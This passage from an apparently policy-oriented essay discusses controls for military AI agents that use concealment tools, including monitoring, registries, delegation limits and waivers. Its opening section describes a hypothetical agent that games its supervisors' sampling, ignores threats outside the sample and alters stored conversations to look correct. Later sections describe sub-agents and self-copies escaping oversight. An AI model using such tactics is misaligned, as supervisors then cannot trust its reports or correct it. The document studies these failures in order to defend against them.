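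In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyze a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads terrorist suspects' group chats. The agent flags conversations in which people seem to be planning a bombing. Its supervisors check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations and compare its flags with warnings from other sources.

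In one failure, the agent has information about how the supervisors choose which conversations to review. It handles those conversations correctly and ignores some threats in others. In another failure, it alters a conversation so that its decision looks right. The supervisors see good results in both cases and leave the agent in service.

A larger sample would help little. Suppose, for example, that the agent ignores 50 threatening conversations out of 10,000, and the supervisors check 500 at random.

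| What the agent can do | Supervisors' chance of finding at least one ignored threat |
|---|---|
| It cannot predict the sample or alter the conversations | 92% |
| It knows which 500 conversations they will check | 0% |
| It can convincingly alter every stored conversation | 0%, even if they read all 10,000 |

A modest outside source would do much better. If other intelligence independently picked up 2 percent of the ignored threats, the supervisors would have a 64 percent chance of hearing about at least one of them, whatever the agent did to its own records.

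Concealment tends to remove that outside source. A compartment keeps other offices from comparing what they know, and radio silence leaves no traffic to inspect. The recorder in the fuel mission partly restores it. If the agent reports that it copied a 2-megabyte schedule and the recorder shows 2 gigabytes leaving the network, the watch officer knows something is wrong. But the officer still has only the agent's account of what happens inside the company's network, unless another source can observe it.

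The chat-monitoring case is hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues do not cover malicious people or groups of interacting agents. They also acknowledge that no such method is guaranteed to find every hazard. Still, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agents and several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against logs.

### Networks that friend and enemy both watch

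The audience clause works best when the enemy and the agent's own side observe different things. On a shared network, both sides may see the same traffic and use the same commercial software to find intruders. A disguise that gets past the enemy's copy of that software will probably get past the agent's own side's copy too.

Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents to run, defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a human remains in the loop for all of this work. In October, the Army was about to make the first awards under Project Griffin, which aims to develop agents that detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond by themselves. Such an agent might mistake the fuel mission's traffic for an attack and shut it down. If the mission were well disguised, the opposite problem would arise, because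 the agent would never detect it.

The army could set its defensive software to ignore the mission's traffic, but an enemy who learned to imitate that traffic would then get in unnoticed. It would be safer to let the software raise the alarm and have a cleared officer deal with it.

The relay could also add a code to each connection that looks random to anyone without a secret key. Friendly defenders with the key could recognize the traffic however well the agent disguised the rest. The relay has to add the code because an agent could leave it out. But an enemy who stole the key could find every mission that used it.

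### False information that travels

Suppose the agent enters a false delivery in a fuel company's schedule to distract the company's staff. The port authority reads the schedule, and a shipping news service reports the delivery. An allied intelligence agency then includes it in an assessment that reaches the agent's own headquarters. The permission covered deceiving only the company's staff, and nobody could have listed all the other readers in advance.

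A unit can often judge how far a false belief might spread even when it can't name everyone who might come to hold it. It could write the permission accordingly:

| What the agent does | Who may be misled | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | People expecting a report | Scheduled hours only |
| Tells one person something false | That person and anyone he tells | Listed audience only |
| Puts false data in a shared record | Anyone who reads the record or a copy of it | Separate approval, and a named officer who tracks the copies |

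The categories are rough, since one lie to a journalist could reach more people than a false entry in an unused database. The table also doesn't address a false entry that the enemy copies into its own systems, where no friendly officer can correct it.

### New accounts and sub-agents

The tools clause limits the agent to two personas, but the fuel company's website may require every visitor to register. A complete ban on new accounts could end the mission if the agent discovers this at 02:00, but letting it open accounts freely would defeat the registry.

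A separate program could open the account for the agent. It would check that the website belongs to the fuel company, add the account to the registry, keep the recovery password and only then give the agent the login. The agent would wait a few seconds instead of until morning, and the cover office could still lock the account.

Sub-agents are harder to track because some agents create them to handle parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators may not see the whole chain. If an agent creates three sub-agents and each new agent creates three more, there are 40 agents after three rounds. Comparing agents with the registry once a week would be far too slow. The agencies recommend barring an agent from changing its own privileges and from delegating tasks without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

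The limits should also apply to the group as a whole. If each of the 40 agents is allowed to send out 10 megabytes a day, together they can send 400 megabytes a day without any agent breaking the rule.

If an agent copies itself inside an enemy network, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, and the relay rejects the unregistered copy, the copy is cut off from its supervisors but keeps running. The relay should therefore accept reports from unregistered copies and pass them stop orders, but refuse them any further tools. An enemy could send false reports by the same route, so the watch officer would have to treat all reports from unregistered copies with suspicion.

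### Commanders who waive the limits

At 05:00 on March 15, an hour before the permission expires, the agent may be close to finding the schedule. Its commander has good reason to want more time. If the rules give him no lawful way to get it, he may look for a way around them.

The permission could let the commander extend the period once by 24 hours, or activate a spare persona that the cover office has already approved. He should not be able to switch off the recorder or remove the auditor, because they are there partly to detect his own misconduct. The auditor should receive notice of any waiver the same day, with the reason and an end time.

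Pressure to waive limits can also come from above the commander. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" in a January 9 strategy memo. The board can waive requirements that are not in statute. The memo lists security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and data-sharing rules among the possible "blockers". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

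Nearly every clause in the fuel mission's permission would be an internal rule, as is the Army's ban on deceiving the government, which appears in a field manual. The board can't waive a duty that Congress has written into law, such as the audits in the commercial cover statute. The memo doesn't mention concealment tools, and officials might conclude that the board has no authority over military deception. But a safeguard is more likely to survive a determined effort to speed things up if it is written into a statute rather than a manual.

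The department also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A mission that lasts several months could therefore change models partway through, and the new model might interpret the same permission differently. The permission should lapse when the model changes and resume only after someone has tested the replacement on the mission's orders.

Commanders may also have a financial reason to loosen limits. The department plans to base future funding for AI efforts mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. It also orders measurements of how quickly its leading projects deploy. The memo has no comparable measure of how well supervisors can see what an agent is doing. A unit that often pauses its agent to ask for approval could score worse on all of these measures than one that never does.

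The department has continued to issue safeguards since January. An instruction that took effect on September 8 requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For proprietary software, developers may use only AI services that designated authorities can audit. These rules cover writing software, so they would not govern the fuel mission, but they show that the department can demand speed and human review at the same time.

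### A registry worth stealing

The registry lets monitors recognize their own side's personas. An enemy who stole it could quickly identify every persona on the list. If the enemy could also edit the registry, they could add an account that friendly defenders would treat as one of their own.

Defenders usually need to know only whether an account is friendly and whom to call about it. The cover office can give them a list of fingerprints in place of names:

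f = H(K, a)

Here *a* is an account name, *H* is a hash function like those used to seal logs, and *K* is a secret key stored on a separate machine. A defender submits the name of a suspicious account. The machine calculates the name's fingerprint and looks for a match. If it finds one, it gives the defender a duty officer's phone number.

The secret key makes a stolen list useless to a thief unless he steals the key too. Without it, he could run the names of all 50,000 members of a forum through the same hash function in about a second and see which ones matched.

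A spy among the defenders could still submit names one at a time, much as Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's case system. If the machine allows each person 20 searches a day, he would need nearly seven years to check all 50,000 members. But he could check 20 accounts he already suspected in a single day, so someone also has to review the searches.

The cover office also needs a full registry with real names and missions. It can lock each mission's entries with a different key, but other offices may still demand access. The January strategy lets the department's chief digital and AI office direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. An office that denies one of these requests must justify the denial within seven days. The cover office has good reason to deny requests for the registry and should prepare its justification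 in advance.

### The cost in speed and secrecy

Slow approvals can also do harm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the cybersecurity approval process keeps useful software from American forces and that delays can be devastating. If the fuel company replaces its schedule every night, an agent that waits until morning for approval to use a persona may be too late to copy the schedule it was sent to get.

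Suppose the two-week mission runs into six unforeseen needs, and each approval takes four hours. The agent waits for 24 of its 336 hours, or about 7 percent of the mission. If approved spares cover half of those needs, it waits for 12 hours. Timing matters more than the total wait, since a single four-hour wait on the wrong night could lose the schedule.

The permission also lets more people into the secret. With the same invented leak rate as in the cover story example, adding a cover officer, a records officer, a watch officer and an auditor to the ten people who already know lowers the chance that the secret lasts the year from about 90 to 87 percent. That added risk seems reasonable if it makes it possible to detect a rogue agent or a dishonest commander, but a unit might judge otherwise if any leak would expose its agent's source and put that person's life in danger.

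Staffing may be the more serious constraint, because someone has to be on duty to read the 04:15 report. Rojas doubts that agencies with shrinking resources can keep a person involved at every step. KJZZ reported that the Pentagon division that manages training on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. A permission provides little protection if the monitor it names has no time to read the agent's reports.

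Better controls might also make agents easier to use. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argue that technical weaknesses, operators' distrust and poor governance reinforce one another and hold back responsible adoption. They base this on expert judgment and existing studies. A commander would plausibly give more freedom to an agent whose last ten missions he could check, but nobody appears to have measured this effect with concealment tools.

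The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and even the eight-clause permission goes further than that. The army could follow the advice more closely by having a human operator run the personas, enter the company's network, and give the copied schedule to an agent that has no concealment tools. The operator would work more slowly and might abuse the personas, as Force did, but the agent could analyze the deliveries without permission to deceive anyone.
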